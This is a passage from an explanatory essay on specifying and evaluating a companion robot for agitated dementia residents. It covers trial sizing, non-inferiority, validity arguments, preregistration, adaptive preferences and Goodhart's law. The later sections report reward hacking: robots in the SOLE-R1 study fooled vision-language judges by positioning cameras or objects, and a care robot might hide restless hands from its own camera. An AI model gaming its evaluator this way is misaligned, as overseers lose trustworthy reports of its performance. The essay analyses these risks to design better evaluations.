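They cannot borrow a threshold either, because their version of the CMAI covers only the evening. Thresholds for the 29-item version also do not apply to the Australian trial of the robot seal Paro, because its 14-item short form combines and scores the behaviours differently.

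*DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* recommends planning a randomised trial around a difference that at least one important group considers realistic or important. The homes could run a pilot in which relatives, evening staff and any residents able to answer say whether each resident seems a little calmer, and then check what change in score corresponds to "a little calmer". Suppose it is 3 points.

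### How many residents, and which verdicts?

The calculations so far treat the averages as exact. If residents' improvements have a standard deviation of 10 points, then with 100 residents in each group the 2.2-point advantage has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.6 to 5.0. That is compatible with no effect and with one well above 3. The homes therefore need three verdicts:

- pass, if the estimate is at least 3 and the whole interval is above 0
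- fail, if the whole interval is below 3
- undecided, in every other case

A 3-point difference is 0.3 standard deviations (g), so the rule of thumb 16/g² gives about 178 residents per group. In a trial of that size, a robot with no effect would fail about four times in five and pass less than once in 400, while a robot with a true advantage of 4 points would pass about five times in six. Settling a near miss takes a much larger trial, since an estimate of 2.2 points would count as a clear failure only with about 1,200 residents per group.

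Like the Australian researchers, the evaluators should assign whole homes to each condition. This increases the number they need, because residents of the same home tend to change together. If each home contributes 12 residents, and 5% of the variation in improvement is between homes, the number rises by a factor of

1 + (12 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.55

to about 276 residents, or 23 homes, per group.

### Is the robot as good as a person?

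Passing the test would show that offering the robot is better than usual care. If the maker also claims the robot is as good as a person, the test needs a third group in which a human visitor offers residents company for the same half-hour.

The homes set a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss they would accept from using the robot in place of the visitor. They then check whether the results rule out a loss that large. Finding no significant difference between the robot and the visitor would not be enough to establish the claim.

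Suppose visitors reduce agitation by 5 points more than usual care does. The margin has to be well below 5, or a robot that did nothing could qualify. It should also be below 3, since a loss of 3 points matters. The homes choose 2. In the table, a negative number means residents improved less with the robot than with the visitor.

| Difference (95% confidence interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.5 (−1.6 to 0.6) | The robot is non-inferior |
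| −0.5 (−3.5 to 2.5) | The trial has not shown non-inferiority, although the difference is not significant |
| −1.0 (−1.8 to −0.2) | The robot is somewhat worse, but by less than the margin |

Counting everyone, including residents who refuse company, can hide a difference between the robot and the visitor. Suppose the robot is 3 points worse than the visitor for residents who accept company. If half of each group refuses, and refusers do equally well in both groups, the average difference is 1.5 points, which is within the margin. The robot would look as good as a person partly because so many residents had neither. ICH warns that when people stop or change treatment, two treatments can appear more similar than they are.

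The homes should therefore also estimate the difference among residents who would accept either kind of visit. Leaving out the residents who refused would bring back the selection problem. *Applying the Estimands Framework to Non‐Inferiority Trials* explains that excluding them this way is unbiased only under strong assumptions, including that users and non-users are comparable once researchers have adjusted for the characteristics they measured.

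The usual-care group is still necessary. If the visitor calmed nobody in this trial, a robot that matched her would have achieved nothing.

### Choosing the settings and judges

Once the criteria are settled, the homes can choose where to test. Gao and colleagues recommend using recorded data and simulation to screen robots before expensive physical trials. The homes could test in simulation whether the robot finds the right resident and stops short of her feet, then repeat the test in an empty lounge. They could write the robot's speed and force limits in temporal logic. Only a trial with residents can test whether the robot reduces agitation.

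Even the lounge test needs rules about what counts as a success. Gao and colleagues note that a 90% success rate with retries is not the same as 90% on the first attempt. The homes therefore set a time limit, record retries, and separately report visits in which someone had to steer or restart the robot.

A robot that completes 50 visits without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 5.8%, by Gao and colleagues' calculation (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). At that rate, a robot that visited a resident every evening for 12 weeks would fail on about five visits.

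Evening staff can judge agitation because they know the residents and see them for hours, but they also know who has the robot. Outside observers could check a sample of evenings before the robot arrives or after it leaves, without knowing which homes have one.

The homes should not judge the robot by its own measurements. It might use a camera to estimate how agitated a resident is and adjust its behaviour to lower that estimate. It could then learn to turn up when she is already calm, or to stand where the camera misses her restless hands. Gao and colleagues advise against evaluating a robot with the same learned judge that supplied its training reward, because the robot may have learned to exploit the judge's errors.

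### From a score to a decision

Even if the robot passes, the homes still have to justify buying it on the basis of its scores. The measurement theorist Michael Kane developed a method for this kind of problem in educational testing.

*Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* describes the method in two stages. Evaluators first write down every inference between the score and the decision, then examine the evidence for each. *Validation of educational assessments* sets out four inferences, which the table applies to the homes' trial.

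| Inference | What the homes assume | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from behaviour to a score | Staff report evening behaviour accurately | Staff who like the robot overlook some shouting |
| Generalisation: from these scores to how residents usually behave | The last two weeks were typical | There was a heatwave, or one carer did all the ratings |
| Extrapolation: from the trial to ordinary life | The robot will do as well after the researchers leave | An engineer came every day to keep it running |
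| Decision: from the expected benefit to a purchase | Three points are worth the money and any harms | Relatives visit less often, or a music player works as well |

Strong evidence for one inference cannot make up for missing evidence for another. If an engineer kept the robot running throughout the trial, better questionnaires won't show how it will perform without an engineer.

The evidence may also support one decision but not another. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool* applies Kane's four inferences to a test of how well people set up a surgical robot. The scoring was well supported, but the link to real practice was only partly supported. The evidence justified using the test in training, but not yet for accreditation. Similarly, the homes' trial might justify buying the robot for the homes that took part without justifying a cut in evening staff.

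### What can robot evaluators learn from AI benchmarks?

Many tests of AI models fail before Kane's first inference because their designers never say clearly what they want to measure. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of criticisms of AI testing, identifies this as a widespread weakness. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a systematic review of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half used a contested definition of what they measured or none, and slightly less than half came with no justification or evidence that they measured it.

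*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies Kane's approach to machine-learning scores, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence that evaluators of AI systems should look for, which robot evaluators can also use. The homes should ask whether their questionnaire covers all the agitation they care about, or only the behaviour that is easy to notice. Its scores should agree with related signs, such as how often staff intervene, and should not merely reflect something else, such as drowsiness. A robot that tired residents out could lower their agitation scores without making them more content. The homes should also check whether scores in the trial predict what happens in ordinary use.

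Combining results is another risk. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that several sound conclusions may not support a larger claim built from them. Suppose a maker shows that its robot detects agitation in 90% of test videos, and a separate trial shows that residents calm down when a nurse brings them the robot. Together, these results do not establish that the robot can notice an agitated resident and calm her by itself, because the people in the videos may differ from these residents, and in the trial the nurse chose when to bring the robot. Testing the combined claim would require a trial in which the robot chooses when to visit.

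*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends that evaluators publish results for each test question as well as the total. The equivalent for robots would be a record of every visit and every resident's scores, which could show whether a few people became much worse despite a good average. Unlike a model's answers, residents' records are private, so the homes might have to give access to approved researchers instead of publishing everything.

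Repeated testing is harder to carry over from language models to care robots. Evaluators can give a language model the same question thousands of times, but they cannot repeat a resident's evening, and her agitation also depends on the staff, the building and whether someone is shouting next door. Hundreds of evenings in one home would reveal little about how the robot would do in another, so evaluators need to test it in many homes.

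### The specification

The homes first measure at four weeks, because most of the experts who answered Liu and colleagues' question about timing thought an improvement was not worthwhile if it took 12 weeks to appear. They measure again at 12 weeks and base the verdict on that result, because a robot's novelty can wear off, so an early improvement may not last.

They date the specification before collecting any results. They could have used Goal Attainment Scaling instead of a single questionnaire if residents' aims had been too varied.

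| | What the homes write down |
|---|---|
| Better at what? | Reducing agitation between 5 and 9 pm |
| For whom? | Residents with dementia who were agitated on at least four of the previous 14 evenings, whether or not they accept the robot |
| Compared with what? | Usual care in other homes, assigned at random. For the claim "as good as a person", also a human visitor for the same half-hour |
| By which measure? | The evening version of the CMAI, which staff complete and outside observers check on a sample of evenings. The result is the difference between the groups' average improvements |
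| Over what period? | Twelve weeks, from the two weeks before the trial to its last two weeks, with an extra measurement at week 4 |
| Refusals and breakdowns | Use the resident's score anyway. Report the estimated effect on willing users separately |
| New sedatives and deaths | Count a resident who starts a new sedative as not improved. Use scores from before a death. Report the number of each by group |
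| Size | At least 23 homes and 276 residents in each group, and more if the pilot shows that the visitor comparison needs them |
| Pass | An advantage of at least 3 points over usual care, with the whole 95% confidence interval above 0 |
| Fail | The whole interval is below 3 points |
| Undecided | Any other result |
| "As good as a person" | The visitor does better than usual care, and the results rule out the robot being 2 or more points worse than the visitor, both among everyone and among willing users |
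| Also report | Each home's results, residents who became more agitated, injuries, staff time, visits from relatives, and every robot visit that needed help |

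## Should the criteria be fixed before the robot is used?

The homes in the invented trial decided what would count as a pass before any resident met the robot. This protects the verdict from people who might want to change the criteria after seeing the results, but it also means judging the robot by what people wanted before they had used it.

### The case for fixing them

Suppose the robot misses its target for evening agitation, but residents smile more when it visits. Its maker might then say that the robot was always meant for enjoyment. Or suppose it meets the target, and a critic who had accepted that target now says that only loneliness matters. Either may be right about what care is for, but the trial's finding about agitation still stands, and the dated specification shows that they are now making a different claim.

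Researchers call this kind of public commitment preregistration. They publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) explains that this separates confirmatory research, which tests hypotheses stated in advance, from exploratory research, which looks for patterns and proposes hypotheses. Both are useful, but researchers cannot test a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it.

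Besides picking the best of several outcomes, researchers can reach a favourable result by dropping some participants or looking at one subgroup after another. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022), in *Crisis Ahead?*, imagine a researcher whose main result is not significant and who keeps looking until an effect turns up in men over 52 living in Upper Austria. They think similar methods could make any new robot feature look good. Researchers can do this without being dishonest, because people easily persuade themselves that the analysis that produced an effect was the sensible one.

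Some findings about robots have already failed to replicate. Ullman and colleagues found that people trusted a robot more when they were involved in its actions, but doubted the result because only 42 people took part. They then ran three larger studies, with 140, 200 and 396 participants, and most of the original results did not reappear. Preregistration alone would not have prevented this, because a study of 42 people would still have been too small. Leichtmann and colleagues also blame unreliable results on vague theories and on untested questionnaires, which researchers can still use in a preregistered study.

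Preregistration was rare in child-robot interaction research, the one part of the field for which a count is available. Spitale, Stower and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction*, examined 296 papers from January 2020 to July 2022 and found preregistered hypotheses in ten (3.38%). They did not check supplementary files, so they may have missed some. Research with adults may differ, and practice may have changed since. The field's main conference added reproducibility as a theme in 2020, according to *Reproducibility in Human-Robot Interaction*.

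A low rate of preregistration is not always a fault, because some studies have no hypothesis to test. In *Embracing Transparency* (2024), early-career researchers in the neighbouring field of human–computer interaction described preregistration as suited to testing hypotheses and not to exploratory work.

The evidence on what preregistration changes comes mostly from other fields. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. Nearly all the ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with fewer than half of the registered reports. Some of that gap may be because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas. The journal's promise to publish whatever the results probably matters too, so a care home that only writes down its criteria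 and dates them should not expect the same effect.

Somebody also has to compare the plan with the published paper. *RegCheck* (2026) presents a tool for this and cites data indicating that editors and reviewers do not check preregistrations.

### What people learn by living with a robot

Selma Šabanović, who studies robots and society, gave the best-known argument against treating a robot's purpose as settled in advance. In *Robots in Society, Society in Robots* (2010), she argues that users and institutions change what a robot is for, while the robot changes how they live and work. She calls this "mutual shaping" and rejects the view that society only adapts to the robots engineers build.

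Chang and Šabanović (2015) left the robot seal Paro for three months in a shared space of a nursing home, where residents, staff and visitors could use it as they liked. People understood and used it differently, partly depending on who else was there to encourage them, and staff changed their views of robots in care. A specification that measured only the calm of the person holding the seal would have missed much of this.

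*Assimilation of socially assistive robots by older adults* (Zafrani, Nimrod and colleagues, 2024) offers a different reason to leave some criteria open. The researchers installed Gymmy, a robot that demonstrates arm exercises and sets memory games, in the homes of 19 people aged 75 to 97 for six weeks. They interviewed everyone before and after, phoned them weekly and collected the robot's usage logs. They developed the categories for the interviews from what people said, rather than choosing them in advance.

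Nine participants, the "Fans", enjoyed the robot and used it regularly throughout. Ten others, the "Skeptics", enjoyed the first few days, then found it slow, simple and boring. One ran on the spot while he waited for it to start the next exercise. Most Skeptics had exercised a lot before the study, whereas only one of the Fans went to a gym. The robot was something new for the Fans, but it offered the Skeptics a worse version of what they already had.

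Whether the robot succeeded would have depended on the criterion. Both groups ended with a better opinion of assistive robots in general, though not every Skeptic did. The robot would therefore have passed if the criterion had been improved attitudes, but failed if it had been that most people wanted to keep the robot. An average satisfaction score would not have described either group well.

But a pattern found this way needs another test. Zafrani and colleagues grouped people by their accounts of the robot, so we would expect one group to like it more. The groups also differed in previous exercise, education and what they had already heard about robots, any of which might explain the difference. The Fans said they exercised more, but the study had no group without a robot, and the pandemic may have affected everyone's habits. A second study could preregister the prediction that Gymmy increases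 weekly exercise among people who do little of it.

People's wishes can also change for reasons unrelated to any particular robot. *Towards HRI of everyday life* (Zawieska, Obaid and Johal, 2025) summarises two studies that found such changes. In Japanese workshops during the pandemic, middle-aged and older people wanted robots to help them communicate with their families at a distance. In workshops after restrictions ended, participants cared more about their own wellbeing and easy-to-use technology. In a year-long design project, 28 older adults increasingly favoured practical functions such as reminders and scheduling, but stayed wary of monitoring. A buyer who fixed the criteria for a five-year contract in 2020 might have ended up judging the robot by wishes its users no longer had.

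### When wishes adapt to what is on offer

Letting people decide afterwards whether the robot was worth having would allow for changes in their wishes, but the robot, or the lack of anything better, may have caused those changes.

The philosopher Jon Elster discussed this problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster called preferences formed in this way adaptive preferences. People form them without noticing, because it is unpleasant to keep wanting what they cannot have. Sparrow applies this idea to care, pointing out that people lower their ambitions to suit their circumstances.

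Suppose a woman in a care home rates her evenings at 8 out of 10 while her daughter visits. The visits stop and her rating falls to 5. The home then buys a companion robot, and a few months later she again says 8 and no longer mentions her daughter. The argument against treating this as a success goes as follows:

1. What people want depends partly on what they think they can get.
2. The woman may have stopped wanting visits because she has stopped expecting them.
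3. If so, her rating has risen partly because she now asks for less.
4. Her satisfaction therefore doesn't establish that the robot has made good her loss.

A comparison group could show how much of the recovery was due to the robot, but not whether a score of 8 from someone who has given up hoping for visitors is as good as an 8 from someone who still has visitors.

The main objection is that this argument can be used to override whatever people say. Everyone would believe the woman if she complained about the robot, but when she praises it, the theorist replies that she has adapted, so nothing she could say would count in the robot's favour. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes made a similar objection in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009). When disabled people say that their lives go well, they are often told that they have merely got used to something bad, by people who would never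 doubt their own contentment in this way.

Adaptation is also often healthy, as when a man who can no longer climb hills comes to love his garden. Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from wishes that people shape deliberately, but an outsider can rarely tell which of the two a person has.

Suspecting that the woman's wishes have adapted is not a good reason to take the robot away or ignore her when she asks for it, so the objection is right about how others may treat her. But the argument is still right about what her rating can prove. The home can respect both points by improving her options and asking again. For example, it could arrange a regular visitor for a month, alongside the robot, and then ask which she would rather keep. If she still chooses the robot, she is less likely to be choosing it out of resignation. This will not work for everyone, since a resident with severe dementia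 may not remember one option while trying the other.

An advantage of choosing criteria in advance is that the robot being evaluated has not yet influenced them. But the residents who help choose them may already have adapted to their circumstances, for example by no longer expecting visitors. Neither these earlier wishes nor the ones residents express after using the robot should automatically take priority, so evaluators should collect both and report any change.

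### When the criterion becomes a training target

Fixing a criterion creates another danger if developers then train the robot to score well on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. People now call this Goodhart's law, and often put it more simply by saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, if developers use engagement as a proxy for companionship and train the robot to increase it, engagement may stop being a good measure of companionship.

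*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example in a care home |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for lucky errors | The home buys the software version that did best in a small pilot |
| Extremal | The measure tracks the goal only within its usual range | Residents who move about less are usually calmer, but one who hardly moves all evening may be ill |
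| Causal | Changing the measure does not change the goal | Contented residents smile more, so the robot learns to coax smiles, which leaves them no more contented |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different aim manipulates the measure | A supplier whose pay depends on the score persuades staff to do the ratings on quiet evenings |

The regressional type needs no training and no bad intentions, only a choice among imperfect scores. Let M be a version's measured advantage over usual care, G its true advantage and E the error, so that M = G + E. If G and E are independent and normally distributed, and the error averages zero, the expected true advantage of a version that scores m is

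μ + (m − μ) × σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_E²)

Here μ is the average true advantage across versions, and σ_G and σ_E are the standard deviations of the true advantages and the errors. Suppose the versions have an average true advantage of 2 points, with standard deviations of 1 for the true advantages and 2 for the errors. If the best version scores 6, its expected true advantage is

2 + (6 − 2) × 1 / (1 + 4) = 2.8 points

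This is just below the 3 points the homes required, though the pilot score was twice that. A fresh trial of the chosen version would correct the error but not the causal type, because a robot that coaxes smiles will do so again in the next trial.

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) documents a case in which robots learned to get high scores from an AI model without doing the task. The researchers used 40 tasks, such as opening a drawer, in four simulators and on one real robot. The robots began with random movements. The model, which interprets images and text, estimated their progress from video, and its estimates were the only reward. The researchers measured true success separately and did not use it in training.

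With GPT-5 or Google's Gemini models as the judge, many of the resulting policies earned high estimated progress but had a true success rate near zero. The judges sometimes mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, or a gripper near an object for a grasp. The robots learned to position the camera or the objects in ways that caused these mistakes. Reviewing 100 attempts by hand, the researchers attributed 42% of the failures with GPT-5 and 38% of those with Gemini 3 Pro mainly to the judge wrongly detecting success.

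The researchers' own judge, SOLE-R1, was also trained on videos of failed attempts. Robots reached at least 50% success on 24 of the 40 tasks with SOLE-R1 as the judge, and on seven with GPT-5. SOLE-R1's failures were more often of the opposite kind, where it gave the robot too little credit to learn anything. A version trained only on videos of expert attempts, some partly played in reverse, was much easier to fool.

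SOLE-R1's developers made the comparison, and newer models may be better judges than GPT-5. The record of true success came mostly from simulators, whose success checkers can be faulty. But such faults are unlikely to explain why so many tasks had high estimated progress and almost no true success. Anyone who looked only at the reward would have thought these robots were learning well.

### Robots that are unsure of their goal

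Some researchers try to reduce the danger by designing the robot to treat its instructions as incomplete. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes one method. In its example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and for keeping to paths instead of grass. She does not mention lava because there is none in the places she has in mind. A robot that takes the reward literally will later cross lava as if it were harmless.

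Inverse reward design treats the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants. If w̃ is the stated reward and w a possible true one, the robot calculates

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w) × P(w)

P(w) is how plausible it was, before the robot saw the written reward w̃, that the designer wanted w. P(w̃ | w) is the probability that she would have written w̃ if she wanted w, which is high if w̃ leads to behaviour that is good by the standard of w in the situations she considered. None of those situations contained lava, so the reward she wrote is equally compatible with lava being harmless and with lava being disastrous. The robot therefore stays uncertain about lava and can plan cautiously.

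Suppose the designers of a care robot tested it only in a lounge where everyone was awake. In a new home, its shortest route to an agitated resident passes a woman who is asleep, and it would certainly wake her. The route gains 2 points of reward. The robot gives equal probability to two possibilities, that waking her does not matter and that it costs 10 points. The expected value is

2 − 0.5 × 10 = −3

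so the robot goes another way. A literal robot would have counted only the 2 points and woken her.

This helps when a reward worked well in the situations the designers considered and the robot later meets a new one. It does not help if the reward was wrong from the start, or if the designers' list of possible goals leaves out something that matters, such as sleep, because the robot cannot be uncertain about the value of something it has no way of representing.

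A robot can also learn what a person wants while helping her. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the idea of an assistance game, in which a person and a robot both try to achieve what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The robot has to learn it from her behaviour, so it has a reason to ask her or let her stop it.

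Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that a resident would enjoy music, worth 2 points, and a 30% chance that she would hate it, worth −3. Playing it without asking has an expected value of

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−3) = 0.5

If the robot asks first and plays music only when she wants it, the expected value is

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4

Asking is therefore worthwhile as long as the bother to her is less than 0.9 points. This calculation assumes she knows what she wants and can say so. If she has dementia and agrees to whatever anyone suggests, the robot learns nothing by asking. Simple versions of the game also assume her wishes stay fixed. If her wishes can change, the robot might do well by making her easier to please, which brings back the problem of adaptive preferences.

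Both methods could make a robot behave better, but an evaluator still needs a standard that does not depend on the robot's own estimate of what people want. Suppose the robot wrongly concludes that a quiet resident wants to be alone. It will leave her alone and score the result as good, because the same mistake affects both its behaviour and its scoring. An evaluator might find the mistake by asking the resident, or by having someone who does not know the robot's estimate observe her. These judgements can also be wrong, but they are less likely to be wrong in the same way.

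An assistance game also usually defines success by one person's wishes, so it does not settle whose wishes should count in a care home.

### Combining fixed and open criteria

The homes could fix the criteria that decide the verdict and leave others open. The pass mark for evening agitation would not change. Researchers would also interview residents and staff and note how people used the robot, without deciding beforehand what to look for. If residents began dancing to its music, the homes would report this as a discovery but not count it towards the verdict.

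They could then revise the specification, adding "evenings spent dancing" to a second, dated version and testing it with new residents. If a useless robot has a 40% chance of at least one false positive among ten outcomes, and the homes test that result again at the 5% level, the chance that it passes both stages is about

0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02

or 2%. The price is a second trial, which a small maker may not be able to afford. Until someone pays for it, the dancing remains a promising observation.

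Preregistration allows such changes, although one of the researchers in *Embracing Transparency* believed that it forbade them. Whether a change is acceptable depends on when people make it and what they know at the time. If a home moves its evening meal, the evaluators can shift the hours they measure without favouring either side, as long as they have not seen the results. If they have seen them, they should apply the change only to later data and keep the verdict under the old version on record.

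Unexpected harms need a different rule from unexpected benefits. If residents start tripping over the robot, the homes should stop using it even if nobody listed falls as a criterion. Someone could break a hip while the homes wait for a second trial to confirm the danger, which is more serious than residents missing some enjoyment while a trial confirms a benefit.

The homes should also keep some measures out of the robot's training. Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, plan to do this with an industrial arm. The robot's vision system would reward each attempt according to how closely the final scene resembles the end of a successful demonstration. Independent checks would measure whether the attempts succeeded, but would not be used in training. The researchers intend to plot both measures over time to show whether the reward rises without a rise in success.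 So far, they have reported results only from before this training, when the arm put a cube in a container in 28 of 50 attempts.

Residents, relatives and staff need to know the criteria to agree on them. The homes can therefore publish what they will measure and how, and withhold only the details that a developer could exploit, such as which evenings the outside observers will watch.

The withheld measure can still become a target, though more slowly. If the developers see the observers' ratings after every pilot and keep the version that did best, they are selecting for those ratings even though the robot never receives them. The homes can limit this by telling developers only whether a version passed, and by using new residents and new observers for the final trial.
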